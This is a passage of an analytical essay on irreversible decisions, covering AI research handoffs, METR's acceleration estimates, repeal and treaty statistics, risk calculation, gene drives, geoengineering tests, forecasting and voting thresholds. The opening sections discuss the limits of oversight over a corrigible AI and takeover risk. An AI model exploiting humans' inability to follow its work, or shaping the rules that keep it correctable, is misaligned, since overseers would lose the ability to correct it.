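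If the AI is corrigible, the group can still give it orders after a handoff, but the group also has to know when to give them. The group would learn about the AI's work mainly from the AI. Honesty helps a great deal, but if nobody in the group can follow the work, they still have to take even an honest summary on trust.

The boundary between advice and manipulation is also unclear when the adviser is far more persuasive than any human. Greenblatt accepts that AI systems will have to extend concepts such as manipulation to cases people never considered, which may involve value judgements. He hopes the systems will ask people for guidance. Even then, they would be helping to define the rule that is supposed to keep them correctable.

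He leaves open who the group would be, and mentions part of the US government as one possibility. The choice determines who could reverse the transfer. People outside the group could not correct the AI, which might obediently carry out decisions they opposed. Greenblatt worries that a company's leaders might ignore the AI's advice to slow down. He imagines leaders who would rather have a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 per cent risk of AI takeover, than a 20 per cent chance with no such risk. An honest AI might also tell staff that their company had been reckless, which would give the company a reason to train it not to.

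A process-based target therefore needs more than a corrigible AI. The people who can correct the AI must include, or answer to, those whose reflection it is meant to serve, and they must continue to understand enough to use that power.

### How close the choice is

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that some AI companies may soon face this choice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

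The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

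Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that meeting the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. The central estimate supports this, but the figure of 1.4 would fall short of the required doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

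METR's findings led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Greenblatt would first defer to systems somewhat more capable than the superhuman researcher. If both are right, a company could reach the roadmap's threshold in 2027 or soon afterwards.

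Not everyone accepts this picture. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, but that many people remain sceptical. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes an older form of the disagreement, in which some observers expect automated research to weaken people's ability to understand and control AI, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing tools.

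The roadmap's plan also depends on a company recognising when the threshold is reached. That may be difficult, because the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The length of task that models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, but METR estimates this length largely from software tasks. A handoff would also depend on strategic judgement, which is much harder to score.

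## How many important decisions cannot be reversed

If one-way decisions are rare, an AI system could support learning by trial nearly everywhere and follow special rules for a few exceptions. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, thinks they are rare. In his 2015 letter to shareholders, he divided decisions into two types. Type 1 decisions are consequential and irreversible, or nearly so, and people should make them slowly and after wide consultation. Type 2 decisions are easy to reverse, and individuals or small groups with good judgement should make them quickly. Bezos wrote that most decisions are Type 2, although Amazon's letter the following year said only that "many" are.

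Bezos gave no figures, and large companies are a biased sample because, as he acknowledged in a footnote, companies that habitually rush Type 1 decisions fail before they get large. A company that is still trading has not yet made a fatal mistake, so its history is a poor guide to how much damage such mistakes do.

Counting decisions also gives more weight to reversible ones, because people can make them repeatedly. A council can change its parking charges every year for fifty years, but it can demolish its medieval town hall only once. As Garfinkel and a co-author point out, a question often stops being open once somebody takes the option that is hard to reverse. The council's records would show fifty reversible decisions and one irreversible one, even if the town hall mattered more than all the parking charges together.

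### Counting by stakes

An alternative is to weight each decision by its stakes, meaning how much worse it is to get the decision wrong than to get it right. Suppose a society makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are irreversible, and that each reversible decision has stakes of 1 and each irreversible one has stakes of 100. The irreversible decisions then make up 1 per cent of the decisions but about half of the total stakes (1,000 of 1,990).

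In general, if a fraction f of decisions is irreversible and each has k times the stakes of a reversible one, the irreversible share of the total stakes is

fk / (fk + 1 − f).

| Irreversible share of decisions | Share of stakes if k = 10 | If k = 100 | If k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| 5% | 34.5% | 84.0% | 98.1% |

Nobody knows what k is. It depends partly on irreversibility, because a mistake that people cannot correct goes on doing harm. Suppose people correct a bad reversible decision after 5 years, while a bad irreversible one does the same harm each year for 500 years. Then k is 100. Someone who cares only about the next 50 years would put k at 10, which would make irreversible decisions 9.2 per cent of the stakes in the example.

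The table also gives every irreversible decision the same stakes. If one of the ten has stakes of 10,000 and the other nine still have 100 each, the irreversible share rises to about 92 per cent. If that decision turns out to be reversible, the share falls below 8 per cent. With stakes this uneven, classifying the largest decision correctly matters far more than counting the rest.

### How often people reverse decisions

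Nobody has measured what share of important decisions cannot be reversed. Researchers have counted how often people reverse certain kinds of public decision, but those counts don't show how many of the remaining decisions could be reversed. Repeal shows that a law could be reversed, at least on paper, but a law may last a century because nobody is able to repeal it, because most people like it, or because everyone has forgotten it.

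In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead count 89 major repeals by the US Congress between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. This count doesn't show what share of laws Congress repealed, and it depends on the definition of repeal. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) notes that a law can also end when the Supreme Court strikes it down, when Congress stops funding it or when it expires, and the 89 include none of these. In another study, according to Good Authority, Ragusa counted a law as repealed if Congress had repealed at least one major provision.

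Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that, of five types of bill introduced over 60 years, repeals were the least likely to become law. The sponsors of a new law can adjust it until enough members support it, but a repeal usually offers only a return to the previous policy. A law is most likely to be repealed in its first ten years. After that the probability drops sharply, as the groups that benefit from the law organise to defend it.

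Ragusa also finds that repeals mostly follow shifts in party strength, such as a united party's return to power after a long time in the minority. He finds little evidence that lawmakers repeal laws for being defective. Learning by trial means reversing decisions because they turned out badly, so even a high rate of repeal would not show that a legislature was learning.

State referendums in the United States allow a cleaner comparison, because little more than luck separates a proposal that narrowly passes from one that narrowly fails. A century after the vote, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed. Voters and legislators could have reversed most of these results, and there is little sign that people had come to support the policies. Most likely, the public stopped paying attention. Of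 the six dimensions of irreversibility, these decisions were irreversible only in the will to reverse them.

Courts reverse themselves even less often. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* finds that 236 of the US Supreme Court's 29,202 rulings overturned an earlier one. Some overturned several, so the court has overturned 292 rulings, about 1 per cent. The overturned rulings had stood for around 29 years on average, and ten had stood for at least a century. The figures include only cases where a majority said explicitly, or in equivalent words, that it was overturning a ruling. The other 99 per cent include many rulings that nobody has asked the court to reconsider.

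Countries replace constitutions much more readily. According to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half last more than nineteen years. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counts 95 constitutions that lasted an average of 43 years in Western Europe, the United States and Canada. He counts replacements but not amendments. Neither figure measures how much changed with each replacement, since a new constitution can keep most of the old one's institutions.

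Governments rarely leave treaties. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counts 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 and only 572 cases in which one country left while the others remained bound. In the seven years after a country left, the other members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it than they otherwise would have. Governments can reverse most treaty commitments in law, but doing so does not restore their earlier relationships.

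All these counts cover recorded decisions, mostly made by governments and often by the American government. None includes a decision like creating digital minds or launching a probe. Researchers can search an AI agent's logs for irreversible actions, but no such log exists for the decisions of a whole society.

### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

A count of separate decisions can miss an irreversible change that happens through many small ones. Elected leaders who dismantle a democracy often do so gradually and by legal means, and usually attack the media and civil society first. A later government could repeal any one of the laws involved, but by the end there may be no free election to bring one to power.

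V-Dem, a democracy research project at the University of Gothenburg, counts 99 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy became significantly less democratic. Democracy broke down in roughly 80 per cent of them, but 46 per cent of the 99 ended with a return to democracy after a breakdown, on average within about five years of the start of the episode. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has returned to its previous level after a decline lasting more than ten years.

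Regimes may not become harder to remove after ten years. Weak autocrats fall early, so the regimes that last ten years are mostly the strong ones, which might have been just as hard to remove in their third year. The same problem affects Ragusa's finding about laws, since unpopular laws are likely to be repealed first. The recoveries are also less complete than they look, because nearly 90 per cent of the countries that returned to democracy since 1994 failed to hold their regained level of democracy for five years.

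Suppose that, in the worked example, 50 of the 990 reversible decisions form five chains of ten small steps, and that each completed chain causes an irreversible change with stakes of 100. The irreversible share of the stakes then rises from 50.3 to 61.5 per cent, but anyone who examined the decisions one at a time would still find only ten irreversible ones.

Garfinkel and a co-author note that one decision can change how reversible another is, and give this as a reason to avoid making several hard-to-reverse decisions at once. An AI system that checked only whether people could undo each step in a chain of decisions might therefore approve every step, even if people could not undo the chain as a whole. To catch this, it would have to check after each step whether people could still return to where the chain began, and whether those who would want to return still had the power to do so.

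### Treating reversible decisions as final

Bezos worried that large organisations tend to make the opposite mistake, using the slow process meant for irreversible (Type 1) decisions on reversible (Type 2) ones as well. He thought this caused slowness, thoughtless risk aversion and too few experiments. A society that learns by trial takes longer to correct its mistakes when it runs too few experiments.

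Countries often reverse decisions to withdraw from international organisations, though people easily mistake these decisions for final ones. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, and in about half of them the country later returned. The United States left UNESCO under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. Its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. Many withdrawals are attempts to bargain for reform, and by some calculations governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave.

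A false belief that a decision is final can make it final. If a member announces its withdrawal and the remaining members treat it as settled, they may not look for the compromise that would have prevented it. People who think a declining democracy is already lost may do nothing during the few years when recovery is most likely.

The number of false alarms a society should accept depends on the stakes. Suppose officials in the worked example check all 1,000 decisions, and their check catches nine of the ten irreversible ones but also wrongly flags a tenth of the reversible ones. They flag 108 decisions, 99 by mistake. If careful review saves a tenth of the stakes of an irreversible decision and nothing in other cases, it saves 90 times the stakes of an ordinary decision, so it is worthwhile as long as each review costs less than about 83 per cent of those ordinary stakes. If irreversible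 decisions have only 10 times the stakes of ordinary ones, each review has to cost less than about 8 per cent. Officials will therefore tolerate too many false alarms if they overestimate k and too few if they underestimate it.

### How much this century may settle

One alternative to counting decisions or stakes is to estimate how much the range of possible futures narrows over a given period. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average. He expects people in 2100 to be much less uncertain than people are now about how well the long run will turn out, because events this century will have settled part of it.

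Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, and that both are equally likely. The variance is then 2,500. If this century's events reduce it by a third, the odds in 2100 will be about 79 to 21 in favour of one outcome. The future would then lean heavily towards good or bad, though either could still happen.

MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to events such as a global concentration of power, the settlement of space, and people choosing the values of the beings they create, rather than to human extinction or the loss of control to AI. He also thinks extinction may determine less about the future than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation.

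The estimate does not measure how many decisions are irreversible. One event or thousands of small choices could account for the whole third. Variance can also fall when people merely learn something, as with the comet that nobody can deflect, so part of the reduction might not depend on anyone's decision. MacAskill presents the figure as his own view and does not calculate it, so others cannot check it step by step. He also says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

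The historical record of reversals doesn't refute MacAskill. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. If AI frees rulers from the limits that ended earlier regimes, past rates of reversal will overstate how much people can reverse in future. That is a large assumption, and there is no precedent to test it against. MacAskill cites a Metaculus forecast that gave a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045, and many forecasters now expect it much sooner. Earlier AGI would bring the technology for lasting control closer, but it isn't evidence that anyone could make that control last.

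## Simulation, forecasting and pilots in place of trial and error

People who cannot try out a decision may still be able to learn what it would do by calculating the result, testing a harmless part of the change, consulting forecasters, or experimenting on a model. These methods can teach some of what a trial would have, mostly about facts, but they are much weaker at showing whether people ought to want the result.

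### Calculating the risk

In 1942, physicists planning the American atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and start a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. They had to rely on calculation, because a small explosion might be harmless even if a large one was not, and nobody could undo a large one.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument at Los Alamos in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Where they lacked a measurement, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei react with each other at about sixteen times the highest rate measured for nitrogen with neutrons. The losses still exceeded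 the gains, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at temperatures far beyond what any planned bomb could produce. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such an argument cannot be taken at face value. A calculated risk is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and the argument may be flawed. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

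P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a smaller stated risk would make no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth with a black hole. With the same doubts about the argument, the total would still be one in a million.

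The chance that a scientific argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of medical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In 1954 designers at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

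The safety report for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, relied on an analysis that put the yearly risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one in 10,000 chance of error, it had about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing a mistake, more than a million times the stated risk. The accelerator had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because if one had happened, nobody would be alive to observe it. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

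Researchers can reduce the danger by finding several arguments that would not all fail for the same reason. For example, the later analysis of black holes at the Geneva accelerator argued that they would evaporate, that any which lasted would keep an electric charge, so ordinary matter would stop them, and that old stars would not exist if such black holes could consume a planet quickly. If three independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. If they share an assumption that has a one in a thousand chance of being false, the chance that they all fail rises to about one in a thousand. Moral arguments are more likely to share assumptions, because philosophers test them against the same intuitions and cannot check them against physical evidence.

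The formula still applies to moral questions. Suppose an argument that no computer program can suffer has a one in ten chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, AI systems have a one in ten chance of suffering. The probability that they suffer is then 1 per cent, not zero. The correction matters most for confident claims like this one and hardly changes a risk that is already large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. They rest on contested expert judgement, which the paper regards as normal in risk management.

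Calculation cannot show how much risk is acceptable. The physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, according to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959. With some 2.3 billion people alive, a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the view that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than "drawing the final curtain on mankind". No calculation could settle that comparison, and almost none of the people at risk knew that anyone was making it.

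### Testing gene drives in parts

A carrier of an ordinary gene passes it to about half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself, so nearly all of its carrier's offspring inherit it. The table shows what share of the gene copies in a mosquito population are the new gene, assuming that the mosquitoes mate at random, the gene does them no harm and the drive always works.

| Release | At the start | After 5 generations | After 9 | After 16 |
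| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary gene | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Gene drive | 1% | 27% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Gene drive, smaller release | 0.01% | 0.3% | 5% | 99.9% |

With a perfect gene drive, releasing a hundredth as many mosquitoes delays the result by only about seven generations of a few weeks each. Starting small therefore does little to stage the decision, as with a self-replicating probe. Real drives work less perfectly, but those known as low-threshold drives can still spread from a small release. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*, by Connolly, Burt and colleagues, discusses using them to control malaria in Africa.

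Developers respond by testing the parts separately. Researchers at Imperial College London and their partners are making one strain that carries a change to block malaria parasites and another that carries the drive. According to Imperial's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m*, they will test the first strain alone, so that the modified mosquitoes die out if something goes wrong. They plan to add the drive only if the change proves safe and effective. In 2019, Charleston Noble, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues described another approach, the daisy-chain drive, which splits the drive into a series of elements, each of which makes the next one spread. Nothing makes the first element spread, so natural selection removes it, and the others disappear in turn.

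Progress in the field has been slow. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* describes how the research consortium Target Malaria released sterile males without a gene drive in the village of Bana in Burkina Faso in July 2019. In August 2025 the consortium released another strain without a drive, and the government then ordered it to suspend its activities, although regulators and the local community had approved the release. According to an August 2026 article in Think Global Health, nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa, and Target Malaria plans no releases in Uganda. Imperial's field trials could begin in early 2027, with the strain that has no drive. In October LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* announced a three-year project, which should inform larger studies.

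These trials can show whether a change blocks the parasites in local mosquitoes and how long modified insects survive, but not what happens when a drive reaches every population of a species. Dialogue Earth quotes a warning that predators may decline or change their diet if mosquitoes become scarce. Resistance to the drive may also take years to evolve. A self-limiting drive would reveal more than a strain with no drive, but it is safer to test because it dies out, so the trial would end before the slowest effects appear.

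Pilots teach something about values. The suspension in Burkina Faso suggests that approval from regulators and one village is not approval from the whole country. But a village that accepts mosquitoes that will die out has not agreed to ones that will spread permanently, and people in neighbouring countries may never have agreed to either. While testing continues, people outside the trial also remain exposed to malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa.

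### Testing solar geoengineering

Small tests of solar geoengineering avoid permanent effects but may be too small to answer the main question. The most studied method is to spray sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight. Models' estimates of how much a given quantity would cool the Earth differ by a factor of about two. In September 2026 the research organisation Reflective published a plan to narrow this range in stages. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) compares the plan to clinical trials.

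After further modelling and laboratory work, scientists would release about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide to watch how particles form and grow, far too little to affect the climate at the surface. They would then make a larger, sustained release to see how winds spread the particles around the world. By Reflective's estimate, the small test would cut the uncertainty about cooling by about a quarter, and the larger one would bring the total reduction to about two-thirds. The research would take at least ten years and cost at least $370 million.

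Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2010 that nobody can test cooling the planet with reflective particles without deploying the method at full scale. Particles behave differently when they enter an existing cloud of particles, because they tend to merge into larger ones that reflect less light. Weather also varies so much that the cooling would have to be large and last about a decade before anyone could measure its effects on rainfall and harvests. By then the test would have affected the world's food supply.

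Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* is partly consistent with this. Only its last phase, a slow increase in actual cooling, would test whether the observed effects match the predictions. The roadmap's tests would resolve much of the physics of the particles, but Robock's objection would remain for regional climate. Volcanoes provide a little evidence. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two, and the roadmap includes preparations for observing the next large eruption, though a single eruption is a poor guide to decades of spraying.

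Gruener describes the last phase as something people could pause, adjust or reverse, which is most plausible at the start. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a couple of years, so if they had been offsetting a lot of warming, most of that warming would return quickly after a sudden stop. The longer the programme ran, the more harm ending it would do.

One feature of the plan is worth copying for value decisions. Before each phase begins, independent groups would set the criteria for moving to the next, and work would stop or repeat if the results fell short. This prevents people from lowering the standard once they have grown used to the project. They would still have to decide what the standard should be, and how to weigh a country that gains from cooling against one that loses rain.

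### How accurate forecasts are

Forecasting has improved more than the other substitutes. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between its ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

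Cheap, skilled forecasts could help with the factual side of one-way decisions, but forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution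 to one of the seven in September 2026.

Most of these errors were underestimates of AI progress. Handoffs and digital minds both depend on how fast AI improves, so people who planned to wait and trusted such forecasts would have believed they had more time to reflect than they did. Todd's own early forecasts were too slow largely because he gave weight to the chance that progress would slow towards its pre-2024 pace. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

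To make a decision, a government also needs to forecast what difference its own choice would make. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, which predict what will happen if some condition holds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a government about the effect of its choice. If only countries with weak economies restrict AI, restrictions will predict weak economies without causing them. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the choice the government did not make.

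The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to measure what the change caused. This may show how much worse forecasters are at causal questions, though real history can't be replayed in this way.

Forecasts of rare disasters are harder still to score. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If no disaster happens, a forecaster who gave a probability of one in a thousand scores 0.000001, and one who gave one in a million scores 0.000000000001. Both scores are almost perfect, since the best possible score is 0. It would take thousands of comparable cases to tell which forecaster was closer, and those don't exist for a one-time decision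 such as launching the first self-replicating probe.

Long-run value is also hard to forecast because nobody agrees on what would count as the right answer. Asking whether most people in 2100 will approve of having created digital minds is easier to score than asking whether creating them was right. But the answer would be less useful, because the beings created by then may include many who were made to approve.

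Forecasters could instead predict the results of reflection on a scale small enough for people to check the predictions. Organisers could pick a hundred moral questions, ask forecasters what a randomly chosen group of citizens would conclude after studying each one for a month, and then convene groups for only five of the questions, selected at random. The scores on those five would indicate how far to trust the forecasts for the other ninety-five. This method would work for a month of study, but it would not show what a society would conclude after a century, when the questions might have changed.

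### Simulated people and imagined futures

Language models can also simulate the people a decision would affect. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The model matched about 69 per cent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the model did about 85 per cent as well as they did.

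Other tests give less reason for confidence. In a 2025 study, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built a digital twin of each participant from their earlier answers to hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new experiments on both the twins and the participants. The twins' answers correlated only about 0.2 with the participants' answers, and varied less. Newer models may do better, but predicting how somebody would live under an arrangement that has never existed is harder than predicting a survey answer.

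Such models learn from what people have already said. A model trained only on writing from before 1850 might have predicted quite well what households would pay for lamp oil in 1851, but it would have had little basis for predicting the later wish to protect whales. A society that leaves itself time to reflect hopes for changes of that kind. Simulations of whole societies are limited in a related way, because their builders choose what to measure. *Freeciv* has rules for winning, so it can show which strategy wins but not whether winning is worthwhile.

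Imagining a future society can reveal values that a survey of its inhabitants would miss. Most readers of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) recoil from its society, although nearly everyone in it is content. Their reaction shows that they care about something besides contentment, which they might not have noticed without the story. But they have never lived in that society, and they may recoil partly because they are attached to what they know. Fiction is best at exposing conflicts among the values that readers already hold.

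### When the simulation contains a mind

A more detailed simulation might solve these problems, but it could also create the beings whose treatment is in question. A rough model avoids that risk and is enough for some purposes. A traffic planner, for example, can treat drivers as dots that keep their distance. But a rough model cannot show whether a new kind of mind would suffer, because it would contain only what its builders had assumed about suffering.

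If a simulation reproduces every process inside a mind, and experience consists in those processes, the simulated mind has the experience. If experience instead requires something a simulation lacks, such as a living body, the simulation is harmless but shows only how the being would behave. An exact simulation of a digital mind is another run of the same program, so it is no different from the real thing.

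Prediction does not always require this much detail. People can tell that a friend will be sad at a funeral without creating a second mind that is sad, because they know how people resemble one another. They have no such knowledge of a mind unlike any that has existed. A tested theory of consciousness could let researchers work out from a design what such a mind would feel. Without one, they cannot say how detailed a simulation can safely be.

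Bostrom called the mistreatment of minds inside a computation "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In 2008, Yudkowsky had proposed a safeguard he called a nonperson predicate, a test that clears a computation only if it is certainly not a person and otherwise returns "don't know". The test may reject any number of harmless simulations, as long as it never clears a person. Researchers could use it before they had a full theory of what a person is, provided they could recognise some computations that clearly are not people.

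Ord and his co-authors would point out that the argument that the test works may itself be flawed. If the test wrongly clears one simulated person in a million, a planner who runs ten billion of them to compare policies will accidentally create about 10,000 people. Some of them will live through the policies that turn out badly, because the planner has to simulate the bad options to reject them.

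The same danger applies to coherent extrapolated volition if the AI works out what people would want by running detailed simulations of them as they learn, argue and grow up together. Rougher methods would be safer, but the AI would have to guess at what makes the reflection worth consulting. A process-based target avoids most of this danger because the people reflecting already exist, but they reflect only at human speed.

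## Voting thresholds and waiting periods

When a group makes an irreversible decision, its rules set how many members must agree and how long they must wait. Both affect how often a mistake becomes permanent.

### The cost of being outvoted

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) look for the voting rule that minimises the sum of two costs. One is the harm people expect from decisions that others make against their wishes. It is greatest if any single member can act for the whole group, as when any resident can order road repairs at the taxpayers' expense, and it falls to zero if everyone must agree. The other is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises steeply near unanimity because anyone whose consent is required can hold out for more.

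Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a bare majority. They expect people to demand wider agreement for decisions that could do more damage, such as changes to property rights. They don't discuss irreversibility, but their reasoning extends to irreversible decisions, because the losing side can't hope to reverse the result later.

Suppose the share of people who must agree is s, the expected harm from being outvoted is h(1 − s), and the cost of reaching agreement is 1/(1 − s). The total is lowest when

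s = 1 − 1/√h.

If h is 4, half the group should have to agree. If the harm lasts longer and h rises to 16, the best threshold is 75 per cent, and if h is 100 it is 90 per cent.

Buchanan and Tullock assume that people choose a voting rule without knowing whom it will favour, and accept that their argument fails where one lasting coalition dominates. People may also choose badly under that uncertainty. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* describes an experiment in which groups of five picked voting rules before learning their own stakes, and gave minorities too little protection.

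### Eleven voters

Suppose eleven people vote on an act, and each independently judges it correctly with probability 0.6. The table shows how often the act passes in a single vote and how often it passes at least once in twenty independent votes.

| Votes needed | Bad act, one vote | Good act, one vote | Bad act, twenty votes | Good act, twenty votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 11 | 24.7% | 75.3% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |
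| 7 of 11 | 9.9% | 53.3% | 87.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 9 of 11 | 0.6% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 92.0% |
| 11 of 11 | 0.004% | 0.4% | 0.08% | 7.0% |

Raising the threshold from six to nine almost eliminates bad approvals in a single vote, but it also blocks seven good acts in eight.

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad act than to refuse a good one. If good and bad acts are equally common, each vote in favour multiplies the odds that the act is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. A vote of eight to three makes the odds about 7.6 to 1, and a vote of nine to two makes them about 17 to 1. Nine is therefore the best threshold for a single vote if approving a bad act is between 7.6 and 17 times as bad as refusing a good one. If it is 100 times as bad, even a unanimous vote is not enough, because the odds are only about 86 to 1. The group should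 then look for better evidence before it acts.

Real voters share information and biases, which makes their agreement less reassuring. If all eleven copied one adviser who was right with probability 0.6, a bad act would pass 40 per cent of the time under every threshold in the table.

The last two columns matter because a group can vote again on an act it has refused, but cannot take back an irreversible act it has approved. If a bad act has probability p of passing each time, the chance that it passes at least once in N votes is

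1 − (1 − p)^N.

If nine of eleven votes are needed, a bad act's 0.6 per cent chance of passing a single ballot grows to about 11 per cent after twenty ballots and exceeds 50 per cent after 117. Repeated ballots also give good acts more chances to pass, and twenty ballots with the nine-vote threshold separate good acts from bad ones better than a single bare-majority ballot.

The group could reduce the danger of repeated votes by counting its earlier refusals as evidence. Over twenty votes, a bad act would win about 40 per cent of the 220 ballots and a good one about 60 per cent, so the group could nearly always tell from the running total whether the act was good or bad. Under most voting rules, only the latest result counts.

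### Voters who can wait

The option to wait never harms one rational person whose aims stay the same, but Messner and Polborn (2012) show in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* that it can harm a group. In their model, voters learn over time whether a permanent project benefits them.

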